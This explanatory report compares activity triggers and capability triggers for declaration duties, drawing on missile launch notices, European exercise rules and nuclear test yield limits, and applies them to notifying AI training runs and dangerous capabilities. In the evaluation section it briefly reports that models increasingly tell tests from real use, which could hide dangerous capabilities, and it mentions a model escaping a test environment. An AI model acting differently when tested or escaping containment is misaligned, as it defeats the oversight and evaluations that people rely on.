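# Declaring activities or declaring capabilities: what triggers a duty to notify in arms control and AI

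## Two ways to trigger a duty to declare

Many arms control agreements require states to share information, and some do so without limiting weapons. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have had to notify each other of every long-range ballistic missile launch at least a day ahead, but no treaty required either of them to announce that a new weapon had begun to work.

Under the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1988), a launch notice gives only the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. It need not mention that the missile is a new design, and neither side has to report whether the missile hit its target. The practice continues today, according to Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026). In August 2026, Russia fired an intercontinental missile from Plesetsk toward a test range in Kamchatka.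 Its Defence Ministry said the purpose was to confirm the missile system's specifications and flight performance, according to Meduza's *Russia test-fires ICBM toward Kamchatka* (2026). Russia chose to publish that purpose, which the 1988 agreement did not require it to disclose.

Governments that worry about advanced AI can similarly require developers to give notice when they begin an activity, such as training a very large model, or when a model proves to have a dangerous capability. Arms control negotiators usually settled for notice of activities, even though notice of dangerous capabilities seems closer to what governments fear.

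### Triggers, and what people confuse with them

A *declaration duty* is an obligation to give specified information to another party or an authority in advance, at regular intervals or after an event. The *trigger* is the fact that makes a declaration due, and it is separate from what the declaration must contain. For example, a duty can begin when a laboratory runs a test and also require it to report the result.

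An *activity trigger* is something a party does or plans, such as a launch, a test, an exercise or a training run. The *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990) requires Washington and Moscow to give 14 days' notice of one major exercise a year, and they also have an activity trigger for launches. An *achievement trigger* is met when a party or its system can do something it could not do before. For example, a missile might reach its full range for the first time, or an AI model might become able to break into a well-defended network unaided.

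The difference is clearest when a launch fails. A state with a duty to announce launches must give notice even if the missile explodes on the pad. Under an achievement trigger, the same state would owe no notice until a missile flew successfully, however many failed first. Conversely, a state that steals a finished design, and has good reason to believe it works, has gained a capability with hardly any activity to declare.

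A *possession declaration* states what weapons, materials or facilities a party holds on a given date. It is typically due on a fixed schedule, whether or not the party has gained a new capability. If a state must declare its holdings each January and a new weapon first works in February, the other side may not learn of it for eleven months. A list of 400 missiles reveals a good deal about what their owner can do, so it is easily mistaken for a report of capability. But holdings and capabilities can differ, since a state may own missiles that do not work, or know how to build a weapon that it has never assembled.

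An *incident trigger* is something going wrong, such as an accident, a theft or a loss of control. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the largest general-purpose models to report serious incidents, according to the law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. An incident may well be the first evidence outsiders get of a new ability, as when a model breaks out of its test environment. But because the duty depends on an incident, an equally able model that causes none never triggers it.

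### Five questions about any trigger

Whether a declaration duty can work depends on some practical facts about the event behind it. Five questions bring them out.

1. *What event starts the duty?* A launch is easy to define, and "the weapon works" is not. Take Burevestnik, a Russian nuclear-powered cruise missile, which falls outside the 1988 agreement because it is not ballistic. Шульга, in *США, Україна та ще 39 країн закликали заздалегідь інформувати про пуски балістичних*, a report for Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service, cites analysts who count at least 13 tests between 2017 and 2019, only two of them "partly successful". A treaty that required notice once the missile worked would have needed a rule on whether partly successful counts.

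2. *Who knows of it first?* The officers who schedule a launch know about it before anyone else, and they answer to the government that owes the notice. With a new ability the first to know may be an engineer, who could have reasons to wait for a second test before telling anybody. In AI that engineer usually works for a company, so a state that had promised to inform other states would depend on the company to inform it.

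3. *Can an outsider see it?* Satellites and radars can pick up a missile launch whether or not anyone announced it, so a state that skips the notice risks exposure. Software offers much less to look at. Schwab, in *Arms Control Trigger Mechanisms*, describes AI as a domain that lacks adequate physical inspectability. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* contains much the same admission from a leading developer: the world cannot at present see what goes on inside AI labs.

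4. *Can anyone put a date on it?* A deadline needs a moment from which to count. A launch happens at a particular minute. An ability that improves a little every month has no such moment until someone draws a line, and even then the day the model crossed the line and the day somebody noticed may be far apart.

5. *Does notice come before or after the danger?* The danger in a missile test is that the other side mistakes it for an attack. That can happen only once the missile has left the ground, so a day's warning arrives in time. Where the danger lies in the ability itself, a declaration of the achievement comes when the danger already exists. Other states may still be glad of it, since they can prepare defences, but they have lost the chance to object beforehand.

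### Rules about abilities that count something else

Some rules combine the two triggers. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which sounds like an achievement trigger, but it presumes that a model has those capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer therefore counts training operations to find out whether a rule about capabilities applies.

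The count is a *proxy threshold*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the danger a rule is about. Troop numbers can serve as one in a rule about military exercises. In practice, a rule like the EU's works as an activity trigger wherever the count decides whether the duty applies, because the five questions are then answered for the training run. The developer plans the run, knows its size and can date it.

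A proxy can stop matching the danger it is meant to indicate. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, cites Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier of AI. He warned that a legal threshold at that level alone may miss capable models.

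### How developers build a model and find out what it can do

The AI models at issue consist largely of weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. During training, computers adjust these weights repeatedly using examples. A *training run* is one planned episode of training.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model a vast body of text, images or other data, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs the developer wants and penalises the rest. Post-training has typically needed less computing power than pre-training, but a growing share of recent gains in ability comes from it.

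*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is a different quantity, measured in operations per second.

A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,200 years to perform 10²⁶. A hundred thousand such chips running at full speed would take about 12 days, and real runs take longer because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Work on that scale requires money, electricity and a plan, and developers estimate the total number of operations before they start. This makes training compute an attractive trigger for anyone who wants advance notice.

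Definitions of training compute still vary. Many estimates cover only the final pre-training run, while the EU also counts post-training and the generation of artificial training data.

The finished model's capabilities are much harder to estimate. Researchers can forecast its *loss*, a measure of its prediction errors, which falls fairly smoothly as training compute rises. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. But pre-training loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows.

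Practical abilities also increase less smoothly with compute than loss improves. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Its smaller versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, but performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

Some researchers dispute that such jumps are real. They blame all-or-nothing scoring, which gives a nearly correct sum no more credit than a wild guess, and argue that a finer measure would show steady improvement. They may be right about many of the recorded jumps, but that would not help someone drafting a notification rule very much, because the harms in question are often all-or-nothing too, such as whether an attack program gets into a network.

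Developers learn what an AI model can do or tends to do through structured tests called *evaluations*. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that yields a score. Red-teaming is less uniform, with people probing the model for weaknesses and dangerous uses. A more elaborate design comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Novices simulate the core steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without, and the testers measure how much the model raises the success rate.

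Some developers have published safety frameworks that tie such results to decisions about release. These frameworks set capability thresholds in advance. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer or government says extra duties begin. One example is the ability to help people with only basic technical backgrounds create and deploy a biological or chemical weapon.

These tests often come late. Developers usually get some results earlier by alternating post-training with testing, but nobody can reliably measure the final model's abilities until it exists. A good score shows that a model has an ability, but a poor score may only mean that the testers failed to bring it out. Better prompts, added software tools or further fine-tuning can also improve a model long after the main training run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that many such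 enhancements have the same effect as a fivefold increase in training compute, and some the same effect as more than a twentyfold increase. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March, tests it in April and finds nothing alarming. In July an outside researcher connects the model to some new tools and shows that it can do exactly what the April testers were looking for. The model arguably crossed the capability threshold in March, when the weights were complete, or in July, when it was first combined with those tools. A government required to report the crossing "without delay" could defend either date, and could defend having said nothing until August. The dates of the training run and the April tests are much harder to dispute.

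Arms control negotiators have dealt with similar difficulties for more than fifty years. Why did they mostly require notice of activities, when each side feared the other's capabilities? And could states warn one another of dangerous AI in the same way, by declaring training runs and evaluations, without first agreeing on when a model became dangerous?

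## Missile launches and military exercises

The United States and the Soviet Union started with the launches most likely to look like an attack. In the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement, each promised to announce in advance any missile launch that would go beyond its own territory in the direction of the other. According to Pacific Forum, the agreement also required each side to tell the other about any unexplained incident involving a nuclear detonation and about interference with its missile warning systems.

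The launch rule left big gaps. A Soviet missile that came down inside the Soviet Union needed no notice, and neither did an American one fired away from Soviet territory. The Federation of American Scientists describes two attempts to narrow them. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required both countries to warn pilots and sailors before hazardous activities on the high seas, including missile launches, but the warnings only marked out an area to avoid and did not have to mention a missile. SALT II, a 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, would have required notice whenever a side fired several intercontinental missiles together, or a single one beyond its own territory. It did not cover missiles fired from submarines, and it never came into force.

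In 1982 President Reagan proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union notify each other of every long-range missile launch. The two sides hardly differed on the substance, and a White House statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988) describes their wording as very similar. Agreement still took six years because Moscow would not consider such measures apart from a full treaty. The provision therefore stayed in the draft of START, an agreement to cut long-range nuclear weapons that was years from completion. In mid-May 1988 the Americans suggested signing the launch provision on its own. The Soviets agreed on a Sunday, and the foreign ministers signed it the following Tuesday.

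### What a launch notice contains

The launching side must give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. It sends the notice through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow where translators and experts exchange such messages.

*Agreement on Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (1988), the full treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists, sets out the detailed terms. Suppose the US Navy plans to fire a missile from a submarine in the Atlantic on 10 June. The United States must send notice at least a day earlier. The notice can give the launch area as a quarter of the ocean, or as a particular sea or bay. It must give coordinates for the area where the warheads will come down, but the United States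 decides how large to draw that area. The notice is valid for four days, counting from 10 June. If bad weather delays the launch until 12 June, or the Navy cancels it, the United States need not send another notice.

The notice does not cover the missile's capabilities because a warning officer only needs to know when and where to expect a launch to tell a test from an attack. According to the White House statement, both countries launched missiles for testing, training and maintaining reliability, but the notice does not have to include the purpose of a launch.

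Anyone can still roughly estimate the missile's planned range by measuring the distance between the declared launch and impact areas. But the launching side can declare a wide impact area, which conceals how precisely it expects the missile to land.

A notice can indirectly reveal more than it states, because a state that knows the date and place of a launch can have its ships, aircraft and satellites watching. Pacific Forum suggests that one possible reason China has avoided a launch agreement with the United States is that American intelligence would know from advance notice when to look. If that is right, a notice of an activity can help the recipient discover a capability that the sender never declared.

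START I, signed in 1991, went further. It required each launch notice to include the type of missile and the radio frequencies on which it would broadcast its telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits in flight, such as its velocity, its acceleration and the performance of each stage. With a few exceptions, each side had to give the other access to this data. That came close to reporting performance, though the recipient still had to work out from the data what the missile could do. These provisions lapsed in December 2009.

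### Extending notice to other countries

In 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a missile from an American submarine. The 1988 agreement did not apply to Norway or to research rockets. By most accounts Norway had told Moscow about the launch, but the message never reached the radar crews.

The scare encouraged the United States and Russia to try something more ambitious. In the *Joint Statement on the Exchange of Information on Missile Launches* (1998), Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to share data from their warning systems and to look into a notification system that other countries could join. Two memoranda in 2000 provided for a joint centre in Moscow and for notices before each launch and within 48 hours after it. They would also have covered space rockets and many shorter-range missiles, but neither government put them into practice. Pacific Forum blames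 disputes over missile defence, funding, liability and tax. It concludes that modest, clearly defined agreements tend to last, while broad and intrusive ones often fail.

The notification system for other countries did come about in a weaker form, as the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, a political commitment that more than 140 states have joined. Members should announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, giving the general class of missile or rocket, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction of flight. They should also report each year how many they launched and of which classes. China, Pakistan, North Korea, Iran and Israel have not joined. The Code does not cover cruise missiles because the United States refused proposals to include them.

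Even the countries that wrote the Hague Code of Conduct have not complied consistently. Russia began sending launch notices in 2004 and stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States was not sending any. The United States replied in a confidential note in May 2010, reported by The Moscow Times, that it would now announce its commercial and NASA space launches and "the majority of intercontinental ballistic and submarine-launched ballistic missile launches". The note did not make clear which launches it left out.

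That exception weakens the system more than the word "majority" suggests. An unannounced launch would be clear cause for alarm if a country announced every test. With the exception, it could be an exempted test or the start of an attack, and a radar operator has minutes to decide which. Russia was better protected than the other members because the 1988 agreement still required the United States to notify it of every long-range launch.

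In 2005, India and Pakistan agreed to notify each other of surface-to-surface ballistic missile tests at least 72 hours before the start of a five-day launch window. They send the notices through foreign ministries and diplomatic missions, and also issue public warnings to pilots and sailors. The agreement bars test missiles from flying within 40 kilometres of the border or the Line of Control in Kashmir, or landing within 75 kilometres of either. These limits make a test easier to distinguish from an attack even if a notice doesn't arrive.

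But the agreement does not cover cruise missiles or missiles fired from submerged submarines. In March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan before it crashed. Extending the agreement to cruise missiles would not have helped, because a state cannot give advance notice of an accident. Pakistan needed a prompt message afterwards, which an incident trigger would require. India did not use its hotlines, and acknowledged the launch about two days later.

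China has not joined the Hague Code, but it has had a launch notification agreement with Russia since 2009. In September 2024, it also reportedly notified the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand before its first intercontinental missile test over the Pacific since 1980. Pacific Forum attributes these notifications partly to China's fear of how its neighbours would react to such an unusual test.

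The most informative notices in Pacific Forum's survey went from South Korea to the United States, under guidelines the two allies revised in 2001. South Korea had to name the missile and give the test's number within its series, so the United States could follow a programme's progress from one flight to the next. Rivals have seldom agreed to such detailed notices, but South Korea accepted them while it depended on the United States for its defence and wanted American support for joining the Missile Technology Control Regime, the main missile export control group.

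### What still operates in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, along with its rules on new missile types. The 1988 launch agreement and the separate agreement on strategic exercises do not depend on New START and remain in force. The notices are mostly confidential, so Pacific Forum infers that both sides still comply because neither has accused the other of stopping. Russia has said it kept sending launch notices after it suspended New START in 2023.

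Russia even notified Washington before a real attack, when it fired an Oreshnik ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. The notice reduced the risk that Americans would mistake the launch for a larger attack. It did not have to prevent the attack or identify the missile, and this narrow purpose probably helps explain why the practice has survived such bad relations between the two countries.

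### Exercises from Helsinki to Vienna

Governments in Cold War Europe similarly feared that a large army exercise could serve as cover for a surprise attack, as Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel, explains in an article for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). An army on exercise has already left its barracks and assembled in the field, so it needs less preparation to cross a border.

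The CSCE, which later became the OSCE, began as a conference of 35 states from both blocs and the neutral countries. In the *Helsinki Final Act* (1975), these states undertook to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead, or as early as possible if they arranged one at shorter notice. The announcement gave the manoeuvre's general purpose, the states involved, the type and number of forces, the area and the expected dates. States whose territory extended beyond Europe, above all the Soviet Union, had to report only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of a frontier with another European participant. Both the announcements and the invitations to observers rested on "a voluntary basis". According to Richter, states announced 72 large manoeuvres between 1975 and 1986, and observers attended 47 of them under tight restrictions.

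The OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) lowered the threshold and doubled the notice period. The Vienna Document, which replaced it, lowered the threshold again. OSCE members last reissued the Vienna Document in 2011.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size at which notice is due | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | At least 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles, or 250 artillery pieces, mortars and rocket launchers |
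| Notice period | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Size at which observers must be invited | None (voluntary) | 17,000 troops | 13,000 troops |

The Vienna notification figures come from the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*. Both later documents set a much lower threshold of 3,000 troops for amphibious landings and parachute drops, because even a small amphibious or parachute force can seize a port or an airfield.

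The troop numbers that trigger notification are a proxy threshold, which negotiators set by bargaining, not by calculating the size at which an exercise becomes dangerous. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reports that the figure for Stockholm was the main dispute of the last three days. The two sides settled on 13,000 soldiers after NATO accepted a higher number than it wanted and the Soviets came down slightly.

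Under the Stockholm Document, any member could also demand an inspection if it suspected an unannounced exercise. Inspectors had to be on site within 36 hours, but no state had to accept more than three inspections a year. Members had to publish a calendar of the next year's notifiable exercises by 15 November, and they could not hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops unless the calendar listed it.

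Forces count toward the threshold only if they take part "in the same exercise activity conducted under a single operational command". The Vienna Document kept this wording. Without a rule like this, every army in Europe would have to add up all the training it did on a given day. But the rule also means that the size of an exercise depends partly on how its organisers describe the chain of command.

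### Zapad 2017 and the 13,000 line

The same 40,000 troops, training at the same time in the same fields, can face different requirements depending on how their training is divided into exercises. A single exercise requires 42 days' notice and foreign observers. If the troops are split into four exercises of 10,000 under separate commands, each requires notice but no observers. Five exercises of 8,000 require neither, unless they have enough tanks or other heavy equipment to reach one of the other thresholds.

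NATO governments accused Russia of doing this in September 2017, when it held an exercise called Zapad with Belarus. Russia announced 12,700 troops, with 10,200 in Belarus (2,000 of them Russian) and 2,500 in Russia (NATO, 2017). That total required notice but was 300 short of the number that required observers. Alexander Grushko, Russia's ambassador to NATO, had said beforehand that Russia would provide for observation only if the exercises met the threshold, DW reported.

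Belarus's official website, Belarus.by, reports that the country notified the other members in late 2016 and invited several neighbours to watch, although it considered the exercise too small to require this. Russia, its partner in the exercise, declined to notify them.

Western estimates of the real size varied widely. Arab News' *NATO challenges Russia on military drill numbers* reports that General Ben Hodges, who commanded US ground forces in Europe, believed more than 40,000 troops took part and that the Kremlin had split the exercise to get around the rules. The Strategist's *Zapad 2017* gives an estimate of about 48,000, based on public sources. Nordwall (2017), in *NATO Challenges Russia on Scope of War Games*, reports NATO's figure of nearly 100,000, spread from the Arctic to eastern Ukraine. Grushko objected to how NATO counted the troops and said there was no proof.

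Part of this was a dispute over what to count. Counting only the forces that Russia and Belarus assigned to the joint exercise could give a total of about 12,700, while adding every drill in western Russia that month gives a far larger number. Satellites can help count tanks, but they cannot show which headquarters a tank battalion reports to or whether several drills are part of one plan.

Russia's record makes the innocent explanation hard to believe, though. According to RUSI's *Zapad-2017* (2017), an analysis from a British defence institute, Russia presented its autumn 2009 manoeuvres as three separate exercises. War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, describes a similar pattern in 2016, when the Russian news agency TASS reported that an exercise called Kavkaz ("Caucasus") had involved more than 120,000 participants, but no more than 12,500 in the southern area at any one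 time. One exercise might come in just under 13,000 by chance, but when this keeps happening, the threshold is probably determining the announced size.

Lowering the threshold would catch some of this, but it would also require many more notices of routine training, and a determined government could still divide its exercises into smaller parts. In 2012, the OSCE instead decided that a state that holds no notifiable exercise in a calendar year should announce one below the threshold. This guarantees that other states hear from every member, but it lets the state choose which exercise to announce.

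### Exercises without warning

A state can more easily avoid giving 42 days' notice by calling an exercise without warning its own troops. The Stockholm rules, and the Vienna rules after them, then require it to announce the exercise only when the troops begin, and to invite observers only if the exercise lasts more than 72 hours.

The exemption makes military sense because a commander testing how fast a division can leave its barracks cannot give it six weeks' notice, and soldiers would soon hear about a notification sent to several dozen foreign governments. But the exemption depends on what the troops knew, which outsiders can hardly check. It also removes the warning period for the kind of sudden mobilisation that neighbours fear most.

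SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, lists frequent use of this exemption among the complaints about how states apply the Vienna Document. Governments can combine it with the size threshold. During one surprise check of Russia's Northern Fleet, TASS quoted Deputy Defence Minister Anatoly Antonov as saying that the numbers stayed below the levels that require advance notice. If so, Russia did not need the exemption.

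### Showing a new weapon to the neighbours

One rule in the Vienna Document comes close to an achievement trigger. The OSCE's *Decision No. 11/10* (2010) sets out the current wording. The first member that deploys a new type of major weapon with its forces in the area the document covers must demonstrate the weapon to all the other members at the earliest opportunity, and no later than a year after deployment starts.

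The US Army showed new weapons to foreign visitors at Grafenwöhr in Germany in September 2018. The visitors saw HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher, and watched live firing by a new version of the Stryker armoured vehicle, according to Stars and Stripes' *US showcases its new weaponry for 28 countries, including Russia* (2018). For many of the countries, it was a first look at either weapon.

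The trigger, deployment, is still technically an activity. But it is also a fair sign that a state has gained a new capability, because armies do not usually issue a major weapon until it works reasonably well. Since the year runs from the start of deployment, states also do not have to agree on when development succeeded.

The information comes late. By the time of the demonstration, the weapon may have been with the troops for a year and in testing for many years before that. States seem willing to show one another a new capability once it is no longer much of a secret. A weapon kept outside the area never triggers the duty. The host also decides what to show, and does not have to reveal the weapon's maximum range or its weaknesses.

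### What the notices prevented, and what they missed before February 2022

Nobody can count the false alarms that launch notices have prevented. Pacific Forum found no reported disruption to the 1988 agreement since it took effect, even though most other arms control between the two countries collapsed. This is decent evidence that both sides find the notices useful, but weaker evidence that the notices ever averted a war.

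The exercise rules worked well for a time. In 1987, observers from the two blocs first attended each other's exercises under the Stockholm rules and could confirm that the hosts were complying. Richter credits these visits with building trust between the militaries. But relations were already improving by then, and the rules did much less once relations worsened again. In 2017, some governments feared that Russia would leave troops in Belarus after the Zapad exercise. NATO did not trust the announced figures, so it watched the troops and saw no sign that any had stayed.

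Keir Giles, a British specialist on the Russian military, warned after Zapad that an obsession with troop numbers could obscure more important aspects of the exercise. Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, partly with troops who had gone to Belarus for a joint exercise, bears him out. The rules had covered large concentrations of troops as well as exercises since 1986, so a missing trigger does not explain the failure to give warning. But the declaring government states the purpose of an activity in its own words, and a government preparing an invasion will not disclose that purpose in a notice. The United States and Britain warned of the attack based on their own intelligence.

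The announced dates were still of some use. The exercise in Belarus was due to end on 20 February, but that day Belarus announced that the troops would stay. Other governments could therefore point to a broken commitment four days before the invasion.

Launch notices have remained more reliable than exercise notices, largely because a country testing a missile does not want anyone to mistake the test for an attack. The exercise rules were least reliable before an invasion, when neighbours most needed them, because a country about to invade wants its neighbours to think it is only exercising.

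## Nuclear tests and new missile types

Launch and exercise notices do not limit which weapons a country can build. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union also began to limit what their weapons could do, so each needed to know when the other had gained a new capability. Because neither would let the other look inside a warhead, their negotiators wrote rules about things both sides could observe or measure, such as the size of an underground explosion or the number of warheads a missile released on a test flight.

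### The 150-kiloton limit

President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow in July 1974. It banned underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

The 150-kiloton limit came out of bargaining. According to *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a Russian participant's account, officials wrote the treaty in about three weeks and printed it on special treaty paper with a blank for the limit. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes the American side. The head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Before the Soviets could reply, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150 because the defense secretary would accept nothing lower.

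A weapon's yield is harder to promise than a number of troops because designers can predict it before a test but cannot guarantee it. A device expected to produce 140 kilotons may produce 155. The Soviets suggested an understanding about such mistakes in the spring of 1974. According to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history by the Federation of American Scientists, the two governments eventually agreed that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not violate the treaty, but that either side could ask for consultations about them. The understanding set no maximum size for a slight breach.

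Neither country ratified the treaty until 1990, but in 1976 each announced that it would observe the limit in the meantime.

### Converting magnitude into yield

A 150-kiloton explosion shows up on seismographs all over the world. *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a conference paper from the late 1980s, says that such tests are easy to detect and identify, but that estimating their yield is "remarkably contentious".

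American analysts made the estimate in two steps. They first averaged the strength of the P waves, usually the earliest waves to reach a distant station, into a magnitude. Then they converted the magnitude into a yield with a formula based on past explosions of known size:

*m* = *A* + *B* log *q* + bias correction

Here *m* is the magnitude, *q* is the yield in kilotons, and *A* and *B* are constants. Analysts had derived the original relationship from American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Both places sit above unusually hot rock, which weakens seismic waves. The main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, is not above such hot rock, so an identical explosion there produces a stronger signal, and the bias correction has to remove that difference.

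Because the scale is logarithmic, a modest error in the correction becomes a large error in the yield. Suppose the true difference between the two sites is 0.3 of a magnitude unit and *B* is 0.8, close to published estimates. A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would then appear to be about 355 kilotons with no correction, and about 230 kilotons with half the right correction.

In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot beneath an Alaskan island. The Nevada formula overestimated its yield at 300 kilotons.

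### How the error produced accusations of cheating

After the limit took effect in April 1976, the Air Force office that monitors foreign nuclear tests began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the office's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the formula for estimating yields needed a bias correction. But to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test, the panel recommended a correction only about half as large as the seismic data suggested.

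That choice made sense for an intelligence agency preparing for the worst, but it was a poor way to judge compliance because it made lawful tests near the limit look like violations. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Reagan repeated the charge in his February 1985 *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance* and did not withdraw it in his 1987 *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives*, while new studies continued.

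The estimates also had a random error, which officials described as a factor of two. For a test of exactly 150 kilotons, 95 percent of estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and more than half between 118 and 190. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below. It was just as likely to be measured above 600, so a government planning to cheat could not count on an error in its favour.

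Analysts could have reduced the random error by combining estimates from different kinds of seismic wave. If *Z* independent methods are each accurate to a factor of *K*, their combined uncertainty is a factor of *K* to the power 1/√*Z*. If each method has an uncertainty factor of two, combining two methods reduces the factor to 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. But the government never formally adopted combined estimates, and policymakers kept hearing that the uncertainty was a factor of two.

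The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* presents the 1977 correction as a way for Carter to avoid confronting Moscow, because it brought tests once estimated at 300 kilotons into compliance. It also says that most of the suspicious tests took place at Shagan River in eastern Kazakhstan, and takes this as a sign of deliberate cheating. But if the correction for Kazakhstan was too small, every yield estimate from that site would be too high, which would produce the same pattern.

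The evidence favours the Soviet Union. With the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still appear to exceed 150 kilotons, but no more than random error would produce if every test had stayed within the limit. Paine was not a neutral source, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that supported a test ban. However, *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) also blamed the accusations on a failure to allow for geology, and in 1990 the Bush administration dropped the word "likely" from its annual report.

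The 1974 treaty called for each side to give the other the yields of two past or new tests for each geologically distinct test area, so that the other could calibrate its formula. But this exchange depended on ratification, and some senators opposed it because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately. The Soviet data that would have resolved their doubts did not arrive until June 1988.

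### The 1988 experiment and the 1990 protocol

President Reagan wanted to measure yields at the test site with a technique called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration expected estimates accurate to within a factor of 1.3, but this accuracy depended on careful preparation. For yields near the limit, an error of one metre in the measured distance between the bomb and the cable changed the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

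In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union tried out their methods of measuring explosive yield at each other's test sites. Several dozen Soviet scientists watched the Americans use CORRTEX to measure an American explosion in Nevada. The result was 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation of the 150-kiloton treaty limit. Distant Soviet seismic stations, using a kind of measurement that Washington considered unreliable, recorded 140 kilotons, as planned, according to TASS.

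The State Department announced that the test complied with the treaty. It was probably right, since 163 is well within a factor of 1.3 of 140. But the United States was allowing for measurement error in its own test, which it had been reluctant to do for Soviet tests.

New protocols, agreed in June 1990, tied the checks to the *planned* yield. A planned yield above 35 kilotons triggered on-site inspection, and one above 50 kilotons also triggered seismic monitoring and measurement by a method such as CORRTEX. The testing country had to announce a qualifying test well in advance because the other side needed time to drill its hole and install its cable.

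The duty to notify depended on a test's planned yield, so it combined an activity trigger with a forecast. The testing country always knows the yield it is planning, even if the actual yield differs, so neither side had to wait for an agreed measurement before the duty began. A government could understate its plan to avoid an inspection. But seismographs would record the explosion, and the government would have to explain why a test announced at 30 kilotons looked like 140.

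The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test seven weeks earlier. The United States conducted more than a dozen tests over the next two years.

### Counting warheads by what a missile had tested

Limits on missiles raised a similar problem. A missile with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs, can send its warheads to separate targets. Satellite photographs of the silo cannot show how many warheads are under the nose cone.

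SALT II used flight tests to determine which missiles counted as having multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), as set out in the treaty text and agreed statements (FAS, *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, 1979). Once a country had flight-tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them, even if the country had also tested the type with a single warhead. Every launcher of a type tested for launching such missiles also counted, except test and training launchers. Each side could have no more than 820 land-based MIRV launchers.

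A country could not escape the count by loading some of its missiles with a single warhead, because the rule classified each missile by the capability its type had demonstrated, whatever that missile carried on a given day. The United States, for example, had flight-tested the Minuteman III with seven warheads but had never deployed it with more than three. The treaty recorded seven as the number tested, and the United States separately promised not to test or deploy the missile with more than three.

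SALT II also allowed each side only one new type of light intercontinental missile, so it had to define "new". A missile was a new type if it had a different number of stages or a different kind of propellant from every missile tested by 1 May 1979. It was also new if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed from theirs by more than 5 percent. Throw-weight is the combined weight of the reentry vehicles, the mechanism that aims and releases them, and any decoys.

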